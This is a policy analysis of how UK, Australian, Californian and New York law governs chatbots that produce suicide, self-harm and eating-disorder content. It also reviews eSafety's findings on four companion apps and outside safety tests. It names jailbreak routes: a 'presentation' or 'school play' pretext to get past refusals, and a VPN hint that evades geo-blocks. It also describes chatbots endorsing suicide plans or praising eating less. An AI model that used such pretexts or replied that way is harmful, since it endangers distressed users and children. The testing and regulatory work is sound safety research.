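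Recovery stories can give hope and reduce stigma, but even well-intentioned ones can teach or encourage the behaviour they describe, including when they end with a helpline number. Figures such as weights and frequencies are a particular concern because vulnerable children may compare themselves with them. The organisations found recovery messages most helpful when they emphasised getting appropriate help, described realistic steps and did not sensationalise the experience.

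The same material can affect children differently, depending on their age, mental health, past trauma and other circumstances. Those consulted therefore thought it hard to apply ideas such as a "less extreme" method at scale. Ofcom gives more weight to harm reduction when it considers whether a poster had criminal intent. The two positions are compatible because a person can sincerely try to reduce harm and still write something that a 13-year-old should not read.

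Some of the organisations also warned about blocking too much. A filter that removes every mention of eating disorders would also remove health information and safe accounts of recovery. Ofcom similarly says that removing lawful posts can make the people who posted them feel more isolated and add to the stigma around discussing mental health.

Most of this advice concerns social media, where captions, hashtags and other users' comments can change what a post conveys. Its examples for chatbots include replies that give details of methods, validate self-injury, explain how to hide an eating disorder or discourage someone from getting help. These examples are useful because, unlike a list of forbidden words, they describe how a chatbot responds to a person. The summary is less helpful on replies that are warm and agreeable without endorsing anything, and it describes the evidence on how chatbots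 affect children as still emerging.

### Five conversations

The table applies the categories to five conversations with a character that a user has published on a website. On Ofcom's reading, the British Act covers everything such a character writes. None of the British categories would impose a duty if the chatbot were standalone. In Australia, the category does not depend on the user's age, but only adults may see age-restricted material.

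| Conversation | UK, adult user | UK, child user | Australian codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy without referral to help | No category | No category | No category |
| Character approves of a suicide plan | Illegal only if someone's intent can be inferred | Harmful to children | Age-restricted |
| Factual answer to a medical question | No category | No category, unless it gives instructions | No category, unless it gives instructions |
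| Recovery story | No category | Harmful if it promotes or instructs | Age-restricted if it promotes or instructs and has enough impact |
| Conversation harmful only as a whole | Probably not illegal | Arguably harmful to children | Probably no category |

In the first conversation, a user says she has been thinking about suicide. The character replies that it is sorry and that she matters, then asks about her day, without mentioning a helpline, a doctor or a friend. The reply does not encourage, promote or explain suicide, though many people would think it a poor response, especially to a child. The new self-harm offence excludes conduct that consists only of omissions, and the other categories also depend on what the reply contains. Separate measures in the codes determine whether the provider should have added a referral.

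The result could change if the character told her not to bother a doctor because nobody else understands her. That reply would resemble the Australian summary's example of discouraging help. It is less clear whether it would fall into the British category for children, because discouraging treatment is not quite the same as encouraging suicide, but a provider would be unwise to rely on that difference.

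In the second conversation, a user describes a plan to end his life and the character, playing a devoted partner, approves. The reply plainly encourages suicide. If the user is a child, it is harmful content in the UK and self-harm material in Australia, and the romantic setting does not change that. If he is an adult in the UK, whether the reply is illegal depends on intent. It is probably illegal if the character's author designed it to respond this way. If the author wrote only an affectionate partner, the reply is illegal only if the law is read as assuming a controller who intended the encouragement.

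In role-play, a suicide or self-harm plan may belong to a character in a story the user and chatbot are writing. A provider may have to work out from earlier messages whether the user means themselves, and sometimes it will be unable to tell. Fiction can still count under the Australian definition if it promotes suicide or gives instructions, but a story does not count just because it is sad.

The third user asks whether taking too much of her prescribed medicine is dangerous. A reply that says yes, and tells her to get urgent medical help if she has already taken too much, is ordinary health information for an adult or a child. If the reply gives enough detail to act on, it could count as instructions, even if the chatbot presents it as a warning.

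Earlier messages matter here too. *Dedicated discussion forums and the Online Safety Act* quotes an Ofcom consultation suggesting that it may be reasonable to infer intent when somebody posts practical information about suicide where others are discussing suicidal thoughts. If a user said in a group chat that she wanted to die and another person replied with detailed instructions, the provider would have a basis for treating the reply as illegal. If a chatbot wrote the same reply to her privately, it would be just as dangerous, but nobody's intent could be inferred from the context. A child should be protected from the reply in either case.

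In the fourth conversation, the character tells a user how it recovered from an eating disorder. An account of finding a good doctor and eating with friends again fits none of the categories. If the account includes target weights and daily routines, it may promote eating disorders or give instructions for them, and children should not see it in either country. Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* covers this distinction for British services.

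A chatbot character telling a recovery story has never been ill, which weakens the case for leaving in the details. Regulators tolerate some risk in real recovery stories partly because people benefit from telling them and may suffer if a site removes them. Removing the figures from an invented story doesn't silence anyone. Stopping users from discussing their own recovery would do more damage, so a provider should probably treat what users write more leniently than what its model writes.

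The last user talks to the character about food for two months. Each reply might appear in a fitness magazine, but together they amount to praise for eating less and less. This conversation may be the most dangerous of the five, and it is the hardest to classify.

If she is an adult in the UK, the provider could consider the replies together. Ofcom declined to list repeated engagement as a risk factor in its guidance, but it expects providers to use any relevant evidence they have of a cumulative pattern. Such a pattern may establish encouragement, but intent remains a problem. Section 184's rule on successive acts does not help much, because it adds up a victim's injuries, not the messages she received.

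*Ofcom's illegal content judgements guidance*, an analysis of the draft by the Online Safety Act Network, criticises Ofcom for focusing on one item at a time. It argues that providers also need to judge kinds of content, including content that does not exist yet. This criticism applies especially well to chatbots, because a provider could not identify the two-month conversation in advance but could ask whether its characters tend to praise users who report eating less.

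If the user is a child, the provider could fairly treat two months of praise for eating less as encouraging behaviour associated with an eating disorder. The residual category might also apply, because the *Online Safety Act 2023* counts harm from how someone receives content, such as repeated messages to one person. But the provider could respond that the category concerns kinds of content that endanger an appreciable number of children, and that this conversation was unusual.

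The organisations that eSafety consulted recognised that lower-impact material can do cumulative harm, for example through repeated exposure to restrictive dieting. They suggested giving users more control over their feeds, which would not help in a chatbot conversation. A provider might treat the whole transcript as one item, much as classifiers rate a whole film, but the consultation summary does not suggest this. From late 2027, Australia's new duty of care may cover conversations that do cumulative harm, because it does not depend only on how each reply would be classified.

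## What providers must do about self-harm content

Providers covered by the law must assess how their chatbots might produce self-harm content, build safeguards and, in some places, check users' ages. They may also have to respond when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, and publish or report what they do. The British and Australian rules concentrate on prevention, while the laws in California and New York concentrate on responding to users at risk and on reporting.

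### Assessing the risk

The UK's Online Safety Act requires providers of regulated services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including content that illegally encourages suicide or serious self-harm. Providers must also assess whether children are likely to use the service and, if so, assess the risk from each kind of content harmful to children. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, existing services had to complete the illegal content assessment by 16 March 2025, the children's access assessment by 16 April and the children's risk assessment by July.

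The Act also requires a new assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation. Adding long-term memory to user-made characters probably counts, because a character that remembers a user's low moods can affect her differently from one that starts afresh each time.

A British provider would find it hard to defend rating its chatbot low-risk just because private conversations do not spread, since the Act also makes providers consider how severe the harm could be.

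Australia's assessment more closely reflects what a chatbot does. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which applies to many websites and apps, has a category for "high impact generative AI" services. It covers any service, including a companion chatbot, that lets users produce material with machine learning and can generate at least one restricted kind of material, unless the service's controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial".

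A provider in the category rates the risk that Australian children will generate each of five kinds of material: pornography, other high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that kind of material, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3, so a companion app could be in Tier 1 for sexually explicit material and Tier 3 for self-harm material.

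The provider must write down its method before it starts the assessment, use people with the relevant skills, and record the reasons for each rating. It must consider the likely age of its users, how many children have active accounts, what controls it has and how the service is likely to change. It must repeat the assessment if a change to the service would move it into a higher tier. A provider can skip the assessment if it accepts Tier 1 and its stricter duties.

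The Australian wording concerns material that children generate, so it fits a child who asks for self-harm instructions better than one whose AI companion encourages self-harm unprompted. A sensible provider would count both, because the child is using the service in either case, but this goes slightly beyond the literal question.

The duty falls on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. Under the same code, a company that supplies a trained model for other businesses to build into their products normally counts as an enterprise service and needs no risk assessment. A start-up that builds a companion app on another firm's model must therefore assess the risk itself, though it may know little about how the supplier trained the model.

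Social networks follow a different code, eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026), under which they assess the risk of a companion chatbot feature separately from that of the rest of the network. A network therefore can't cite its moderators' success at removing posts as evidence that its chatbot is safe.

### Ofcom's measures and how well they fit

In the UK, the provider next chooses measures to reduce the risks it has found. Ofcom recommends measures in its codes, and a provider that adopts the relevant ones counts as having met the duties they address. It may use other measures if it can explain how they meet the duties.

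Ofcom argued in its 2024 letter that many of these measures, such as having a named person accountable for compliance and a content moderation function, would also protect people from generative AI. The children's codes contain more than 40 measures, including changing algorithms to filter harmful content out of children's feeds, according to the BBC's *Overhaul algorithms and age checks or face fines, tech firms told*. The table shows how some of Ofcom's measures would work on a site where users publish characters.

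| Measure | Fit with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Named person accountable for compliance | Good |
| Content moderation | Good for a character's description; weak for its replies |
| Easy reporting of harmful content | Works only if the user at risk makes the report |
| Filtering children's feeds | Works for lists of suggested characters, not for replies |
| Hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones | Works for copied images, not for newly written text |
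| Blocking or muting other users | Little use when the other party is software |
| Helpline information alongside searches about suicide | Good for searches; unclear for conversation |

Moderators can catch harmful characters more easily than harmful conversations. They can delete a published character called "Ana, your thinspiration coach" so that nobody else can use it. But if an ordinary school-friend character starts praising a girl for skipping lunch, moderators won't know until somebody reports the conversation.

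A better measure would be to test a sample of characters before and after each model change, using conversations in which the user reports eating less. The Act's duties are broad enough to support this because they cover a service's design. However, a small provider that copies measures written for social networks may never think of it.

The safety duties also cover only certain kinds of content. Taylor Wessing questions whether output from a chatbot the provider controls triggers them, even inside a social network. If it does not, an Instagram-style app would have to act on a user's post but perhaps not on what its own official chatbot writes in private chats. Ofcom avoids this difficulty for user-made characters by treating their replies as user-generated content.

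After the government made the self-harm offence a priority offence, Ofcom announced that it was extending its measures on illegal suicide material to serious self-harm. It published a draft of the amended code for user-to-user services on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft amended Illegal Content Codes of Practice*. The code does more for someone whom other users encourage to self-harm than for someone whose AI companion encourages it, because it still applies only to illegal content on a user-to-user service.

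### The code changes of 16 November 2026

Ofcom's latest changes add little for chatbots. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a new code on technology that proactively looks for illegal content, and amendments to four others. User-to-user services and search services each have two of the amended codes, one on illegal content and one on the protection of children.

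Ofcom's *Statement* of 16 November summarises the decisions. Most of the measures it lists concern child sexual abuse, grooming and terrorism, and none is designed for chatbots, suicide or self-harm. The list is not exhaustive, but a summary about protecting children would probably mention such measures if there were any.

Two measures could still affect a site with user-made characters. Ofcom recommends banning users who "generate" child sexual abuse content as well as those who share or upload it. That seems to cover someone who makes such material with a site's image tool but never posts it, if the material falls under the Act. Ofcom also recommends sanctions for users who share illegal content. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, adds that the sanctions policies should also cover content harmful to children. A site could therefore suspend someone who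 keeps publishing pro-anorexia characters. However, sanctioning users does not prevent harmful replies from a model that no user set out to make dangerous.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed automated tools to detect illegal suicide content. The decisions it lists do not include these tools, and it plans to consult in spring 2027 on proactive technology for a broader range of harms. Such tools would suit chatbots better than most existing measures, because software can check a reply before the user sees it. The delay is understandable if Ofcom doubts the tools' accuracy, but it leaves the codes without the measure that chatbot providers could use most easily.

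None of the November changes is in force yet. Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither House does, Ofcom may issue the codes. They would take effect 21 days later, in early 2027 at the soonest.

### Keeping restricted material out of the model's answers

Australia's code gives providers a more direct reason to change what the model writes. A provider whose controls reduce the risk of generating self-harm material to an immaterial level leaves the high-impact category and no longer has the duties attached to it. The code does not completely ban chatbots from generating such material for adults.

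A provider might train its companion not to discuss methods of suicide, run a second model that checks each reply, and block users who repeatedly try to get round both. It might then test the product with the slang that teenagers use. If almost nothing gets through, the provider can argue that the remaining risk is immaterial. It can't argue this if the tests show that a child can get instructions by calling the conversation a school play. In that case, it must rate the risk and follow the measures for its tier.

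"Immaterial" is a demanding standard, and the code gives no percentage for it. One failure in ten thousand replies may be immaterial for an app with a few hundred users but not for an assistant that answers millions of questions a day. The code requires risk assessments to consider scale, among other factors, so a large provider should expect to need a lower failure rate.

A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide would do well on this part of the Australian test, but it would cut off a user who may have told nobody else.

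### Checking ages, or removing the capability

The UK and Australia both let a provider avoid some age checks by making its service safer for everyone. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a user-to-user service that children are likely to use must have highly effective age assurance to keep them from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, unless its terms prohibit that content for all users. A provider that relies on this exception must still run proportionate systems to prevent children from encountering the content.

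Similarly, a provider can put its chatbot outside the pornography rules by preventing it from generating pornography. Inside Global Tech mentions keyword blockers as one way to do this, but they are poorly suited to self-harm content. "I can't do this any more" may be about suicide or about difficult homework, and a filter that blocks the word "suicide" will also block the name of a helpline that contains it.

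The Australian exception is stricter as written because it starts from what the chatbot can actually produce, while the British one starts from what the provider prohibits. The difference narrows when a British provider's ban fails badly, because the provider then breaches its duty to have effective systems, but Ofcom still has to show that the systems were inadequate.

Age checks make more sense for erotica than for self-harm material. Many adults want a chatbot that writes erotica, and a company can reasonably sell it to them. Hardly any company wants its chatbot to encourage adults to starve themselves, so the obvious choice for self-harm material is to remove the capability. An age check is mostly a fallback for a provider whose filters don't work well enough.

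New York's AI companion law applies its crisis duties to every user, so providers do not need to know a user's age to meet them. California's SB 243 also applies its self-harm protocol to every user, but the state's extra protections for minors depend on age.

British ministers could also impose age limits under section 214A of the Online Safety Act, a power over children's access added by Part 3 (*Online safety etc*) of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. In June, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Prime Minister was expected to announce curbs that extended to chatbots. The social media ban that ministers have since described does not clearly cover standalone chatbots.

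### When a user discloses suicidal thoughts

California and New York have rules for how chatbots must respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 forbids operators to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or mentions self-harm, the protocol must include a notice referring the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line.

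New York requires operators of AI companions to take reasonable steps to recognise when users express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves, and to respond. When the system detects such a message, it must refer the user to crisis services such as the 988 hotline. Users see much the same notice under California's law, but New York's law explicitly requires detection, while California's implies it, since an operator can't send the notice without detecting the disclosure.

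California's statute does not define "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Read literally, the phrase could include a gentle question about how long the user has felt this way. A cautious operator could therefore have its chatbot show the hotline number and refuse to say anything else. A court would probably accept a supportive reply, because the protocol is meant to protect the user, but an operator's lawyers may prefer the refusal.

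Neither state requires the company to call anyone. The user may ignore the notice, close it or be unable to face a phone call. China's draft measures of December 2025 went much further. If users explicitly said they intended suicide or self-harm, the provider would have had to have a person take over the conversation and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Having a person take over the conversation could save a life, and it gives the provider a reason to employ qualified staff. But those staff would read some of the most private things users write. Contacting a guardian may endanger a child whose parent is causing the distress, and children who know the app will contact a parent may stop telling it anything. A provider with millions of users would also get many false alarms from things like song lyrics and jokes about exams. These objections are stronger against automatic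 contact than against letting users choose to talk to trained staff.

In Australia, Julie Inman Grant has promised that a young person who searches for suicide or self-harm content will see a helpline as the first result (Medianet), but that duty applies to search engines. eSafety's factsheet on the age-restricted codes includes chatbots among the services that may have to check ages, but mentions no duty to recognise a disclosure or reply with a helpline number. The factsheet is only a summary, and providers must also follow the detailed measures for their tier. The codes mainly aim to keep restricted material away from children rather than to help a child in danger.

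In Britain, Ofcom similarly recommends that large general search services show crisis prevention information when people search for suicide. For riskier user-to-user services, it recommends pointing children to support when they report, post or search for certain harmful content. A popular assistant with web search should therefore show a helpline if a user searches for suicide methods. The case for showing one is much less clear when the user writes "nobody would notice if I was gone", because that is not a search, and a message to a private assistant is not really a post.

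Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on crisis response recommends that certain services prepare a protocol for crises, which it defines as extraordinary situations with a serious threat to public safety. The word "crisis" can mislead a chatbot provider, because a riot that sets off a surge of illegal posts could count but one suicidal teenager would not. The measures have been in force since 2 November 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Some large services also need a dedicated channel for the police. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children CoP* tied that measure to risks of abuse, hatred and violence, but not suicide or self-harm.

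### What providers must publish or report

SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their self-harm protocols on their websites. From 1 July 2027, they must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

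The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A high number may reflect an unusually distressed group of users, a sensitive detector or many users writing crime fiction, while a low number may reflect a safe product or a detector that misses most disclosures. The number would be more informative if companies also reported how many users they have and the share of disclosures their systems missed, though they can estimate that share only by testing.

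British providers keep written records of their risk assessments. If a children's risk assessment finds harmful content of a kind the Act does not name, they must also tell Ofcom what kind it is and how common it is. This duty could be useful for chatbots. For example, a character site would have to tell Ofcom if it found that its characters often urged children to cut themselves off from friends, and judged that this was harmful to an appreciable number of them. The Act does not require a provider to tell Ofcom, a doctor or the police that a particular user is suicidal.

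The Australian code requires providers to record their ratings and the reasons for them. From late 2027, the new duty of care will also require a written risk assessment every year. New York's law, unlike California's, does not require an annual report, so New York regulators will learn less about how often users in crisis talk to companion chatbots.

### One companion app in three places

A hypothetical company offers the same companion app in the UK, Australia and California. Its characters remember users and ask about their feelings. The app writes only text, does not search the web and does not let users share anything. Its filters stop most self-harm material but not all of it, and the company has rated that risk as high in Australia. A 15-year-old, who has told the app his age, and a 30-year-old both write that they have been thinking about killing themselves.

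| Place | What the company owes the 15-year-old | What it owes the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Online Safety Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Australia, current codes | An age check that keeps him from self-harm material | The same check, after which he may see the material |
| California, SB 243 | A referral to a crisis service and a protocol against self-harm content, plus reminders to take a break | A referral to a crisis service and a protocol against self-harm content |

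In California the company must show both users a hotline number or similar referral. Because it knows the 15-year-old's age, it must also tell him that he is talking to AI and remind him at least every three hours to take a break. Either user may be able to sue if he is injured because the company failed to show the referral.

The Australian company must keep the 15-year-old from seeing replies that encourage suicide. Checking ages only when a user reaches restricted material would be difficult, because the company does not want its chatbot to write such replies for anyone. If the character answers "that sounds really hard" and changes the subject, it has produced no self-harm material, so the age-check duty does not require a better reply.

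The age check also does little for the 30-year-old, who may see lawful self-harm material once he has proved his age. The principle that adults may choose what they see is reasonable for someone looking for a grim film, but much less convincing for a man who has just said he is thinking of killing himself.

In the UK, the company would not breach any duty under the Online Safety Act even if a character encouraged the 15-year-old to harm himself. The Act does not require the company to assess the danger beforehand, filter the replies or mention a helpline. Other law could still apply. For instance, his parents might sue, or the police might investigate if they found that a person had intended the reply.

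The company's duties in Britain change if it lets users publish characters, because Ofcom reads the law as treating those characters' replies as user-generated content. For the 15-year-old, the company would have to run systems that prevent the characters from encouraging suicide, and either prohibit such content for everyone or check ages effectively. For the 30-year-old, it would have to deal only with illegal encouragement, which is hard to identify because it depends on a person's intent and a model produced the words. It would still have no clear duty to respond to either user's disclosure with a referral.

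### What would remain after the planned British rules

The government wants to close the gap for standalone chatbots by extending illegal content duties to them. DCMS cites content that encourages suicide and self-harm as an example of what the proposals would address. It expects providers to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it.

These duties would improve the app. A company that has to assess the risk of illegal encouragement will probably test how its characters respond to suicidal users, and the filters it then adds won't depend on inferring anyone's intent. Most providers would find it easier to block all encouragement than only the criminal kind, so the duties could stop more of the worst replies than the law requires.

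A company that did only what the law required could still dispute intent and ignore lawful content that harms children. It would have to find out which users were children only as far as their ages affected the risk of illegal content, and it could respond to a disclosure of self-harm with sympathy alone.

Ministers might be able to go a little further. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the new power covers the Act's existing duties on illegal content "as well as other duties". Those could include a crisis protocol on California's model, if ministers can show that it reduces the risk of harm from illegal AI content. They would have a fair argument for requiring a referral when the chatbot has already encouraged a user to self-harm. Requiring one for everyone who discloses suicidal thoughts would be harder to justify, because a disclosure is neither illegal nor AI-generated,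 and a merely inadequate reply is not illegal either.

Ministers could also use their power over children's access to bar under-18s from companion apps or from some of their functions. That would protect the 15-year-old from this app if the age check worked, but it would not help the 30-year-old. It also would not help children who use a general assistant, unless ministers restricted that too. Restricting access is a poor way to improve a service's replies, and a child still allowed to use the assistant would have no more right to a helpline number than before.

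## What tests show about the safeguards

Outsiders have had few chances to check whether filters and crisis messages work. The fullest official account comes from answers that eSafety required from four companion services. Independent tests mostly cover the big general-purpose chatbots, and the best-known test used a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

### What four companion services told eSafety

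On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they met Australia's non-binding Basic Online Safety Expectations. The notices are enforceable through civil penalties, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*.

eSafety's questions covered July to September 2025. The regulator asked how each company checked ages, enforced its terms, trained and tested its models, and filtered what users typed and what the models wrote. It also asked how many people worked on safety. eSafety (2026) published the results on 24 March.

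eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* relies on the companies' own answers, and the regulator notes that it ran no technical tests to verify them. Companies have little reason to invent gaps in their safeguards, so the gaps they admit to are more reliable evidence than their assurances that the safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
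| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Referral to support when a user mentions self-harm | Yes | No, though Chai's answers conflict | No | No |
| Self-harm checks on what users type | All models | Some models | Half of models | None |
| Self-harm checks on replies | All relevant models | All but one relevant model | Some models | None |
| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None | None |

Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI all relied on users to state their age, on app store ratings, or on both. Apple's store enforced its ratings only if parental controls were on. Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI suspended or banned the accounts of users they found to be below their minimum age, but Chai did nothing. Chub AI blocked adult characters for Australians from July 2025, but when people searched for some of those characters, it showed a message suggesting a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

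Character.AI checked messages against a list of suicide and self-harm terms, and directed users to support when it found a match. For under-18s, it also ran a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, on the chatbot's replies. Chub AI did not check users' messages for self-harm.

Chai said it passed flagged messages to a separate model that provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety nevertheless lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help, and does not explain the conflict. Nomi said it trained its language model to notice distress and respond with empathy, which is reasonable because a good model can recognise despair that a word list would miss. But an empathetic reply does not by itself direct the user to help, and a companion that plays a devoted partner may be a poor judge of when to step out of the role.

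The filtering figures are based on the number of models, not conversations, so a service could check most of its models and still leave unchecked the one that handles nearly every chat. Half of Nomi's models, including its own proprietary model, had no self-harm checks on users' messages. eSafety gives the share of Nomi's models with no checks on their replies as 17% in one place and 83% in another, so it is unclear whether Nomi checked most of its models or only a few.

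None of the companies supplied a usable error rate for its filters. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording them, and Chai described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured how many of its alerts were correct and how many cases it caught, but eSafety published no numbers.

Safety staffing differed just as much. Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. Chai's 6.5 safety staff included engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide, Chai 28 and Nomi two. These small numbers don't show that the apps were safe, because usually only the user at risk can report a private conversation.

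The answers about child sexual abuse material were also poor. Nomi suspended people for just seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate it, and neither Nomi nor Chai said it reported such material to the authorities.

### What the companies have changed

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and stopped offering its chat function to under-18s there. It also told eSafety that it was developing software to recognise emotional distress in users. Nomi added a hidden instruction telling its companions not to encourage self-harm, and promised further age checks. Chai began redirecting some harmful prompts, improved its reporting tools, and ended free access for Australians on 8 March 2026.

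Chai's paywall probably reduces the number of children on the app, but it does not verify age, so a 15-year-old with a gift card could still subscribe. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. eSafety counts this among the changes made since it sent its notices, although its report dates the withdrawal to 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notices.

Other pressures may explain some of the changes. The Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect the day after Chai's paywall, and Character.AI was facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Inman Grant said the codes require companion chatbots to provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services", though eSafety's factsheet on the codes does not mention this requirement. If the codes do require this, a service that gave the same answers about referral today could be breaking them.

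### Tests by outsiders

Researchers usually test chatbots by posing as users. In the most recent such test, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers held long conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot and tried to obtain material related to seven harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. Roughly one in three attempts succeeded, and the researchers got the chatbots to help with six of the seven harms.

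When the researchers put the same request to all four chatbots, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT fell in between. The one-in-three figure covers several harms and comes from people trying to defeat the safeguards, so it does not estimate how often a distressed teenager would get a dangerous reply. The difference between products is more useful because it suggests Gemini's failure was avoidable.

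The best-known test dates from 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group whose work Baroness Kidron cited, opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds. One had suicidal thoughts, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes one conversation per account, lasting up to two hours and built around 20 prompts.

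The researchers then sent the 60 prompts directly to the model 20 times each. According to a summary of CCDH's *Fake friend*, they classed 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful, and nearly half of these also suggested a follow-up. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned the user about the danger but then gave detailed, personalised plans (report carried by Global News, 2025). Many of these replies would have passed a test that checked only for a warning.

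CCDH's conversations used GPT-4o. In slides from May 2026, CCDH (2026) reported that the newer GPT-5 gave harmful responses 53% of the time, against 43% for the older model. The comparison is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, because CCDH's two figures for the older generation also differ by ten points. The results evidently depend a good deal on which prompts the researchers choose.

Viscount Colville also seems to have cited the 2025 test in the House of Lords. He told peers that the Online Safety Act Network had tried ChatGPT-5 with a 13-year-old persona and received dangerous advice on self-injury within two minutes and on overdosing within 40 minutes (Parallel Parliament). In November 2025 Baroness Berger had credited the same timings to CCDH (Parallel Parliament (2025)), and CCDH's slides match them. Colville probably named the wrong group and the wrong model. The network may have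 run a similar test, but it is very unlikely to have recorded identical timings.

CCDH also tested whether OpenAI responds to reports of harmful answers. On 16 September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin held two conversations with ChatGPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily answer, they sometimes got a reply by saying that the request was for a presentation. They then reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form for EU users. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

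OpenAI reported better results from its own tests. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such score can be.

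Long conversations remain a particular problem, as Peart and colleagues found. The *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* from Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, warns that safeguards can weaken over long interactions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. When the warning signs were spread over several separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

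Regulators may soon have their own evidence. In June 2026 Ofcom announced research on ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, using accounts its staff create on Ofcom devices (Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026)).

### Why most alerts can be false

Two numbers describe how accurately a system recognises users at risk. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and specificity is the share of other users it does not flag. The share of its alerts that are correct also depends on how common the risk is.

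In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that the estimate might change significantly, and it did not update the figure when it announced its new safeguards in May 2026.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week. At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 of them show these signs. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 people, or 9,985. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 alerts, about 12%, are correct.

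The accuracy figures are illustrative because companies have published little about their detectors. The table shows how the result changes with specificity and the share of users at risk.

| Users at risk | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 2% | 99% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |

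The last row might describe a companion app that attracts many lonely or distressed people. The same detector would be far more reliable there than on a general assistant, where very few conversations involve suicide. A test set in which half of the conversations involve suicide is therefore a poor basis for judging a detector.

False alerts also accumulate over time. If a detector with 99% specificity checked users weekly and made its errors at random, about 41% of users who were never at risk would receive at least one false alert within a year. In practice, the errors would fall more often on the same people, such as crime novelists or nurses with professional questions, so fewer users would be affected but some would be flagged repeatedly.

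The detector also works only from what people write. In the survey for eSafety, 47% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion said it had made them feel something negative. eSafety says fewer than half of those children had ever told the AI about it.

### What an alert can justify

A 12% hit rate is acceptable if the only response is a short message with a helpline number. Most people who see it don't need it, but they lose only a few seconds, and 1,350 people get a number they might use. False alarms do more harm if the message replaces a helpful answer or appears so often that users stop reading it.

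Human review is much more expensive. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 11,335 conversations, a company would need about 24 full-time reviewers per million users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so it would need over 21,000 reviewers. Strangers would also read the private conversations of almost 10,000 people per million users who had given no sign of planning suicide.

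A second automated check would reduce the number of alerts. If it kept 90% of the correct alerts and only 5% of the false ones, 1,215 correct and about 500 false alerts would remain, so about 71% would be correct. But the system would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, and the second check would remove fewer false alerts if it made the same mistakes as the first.

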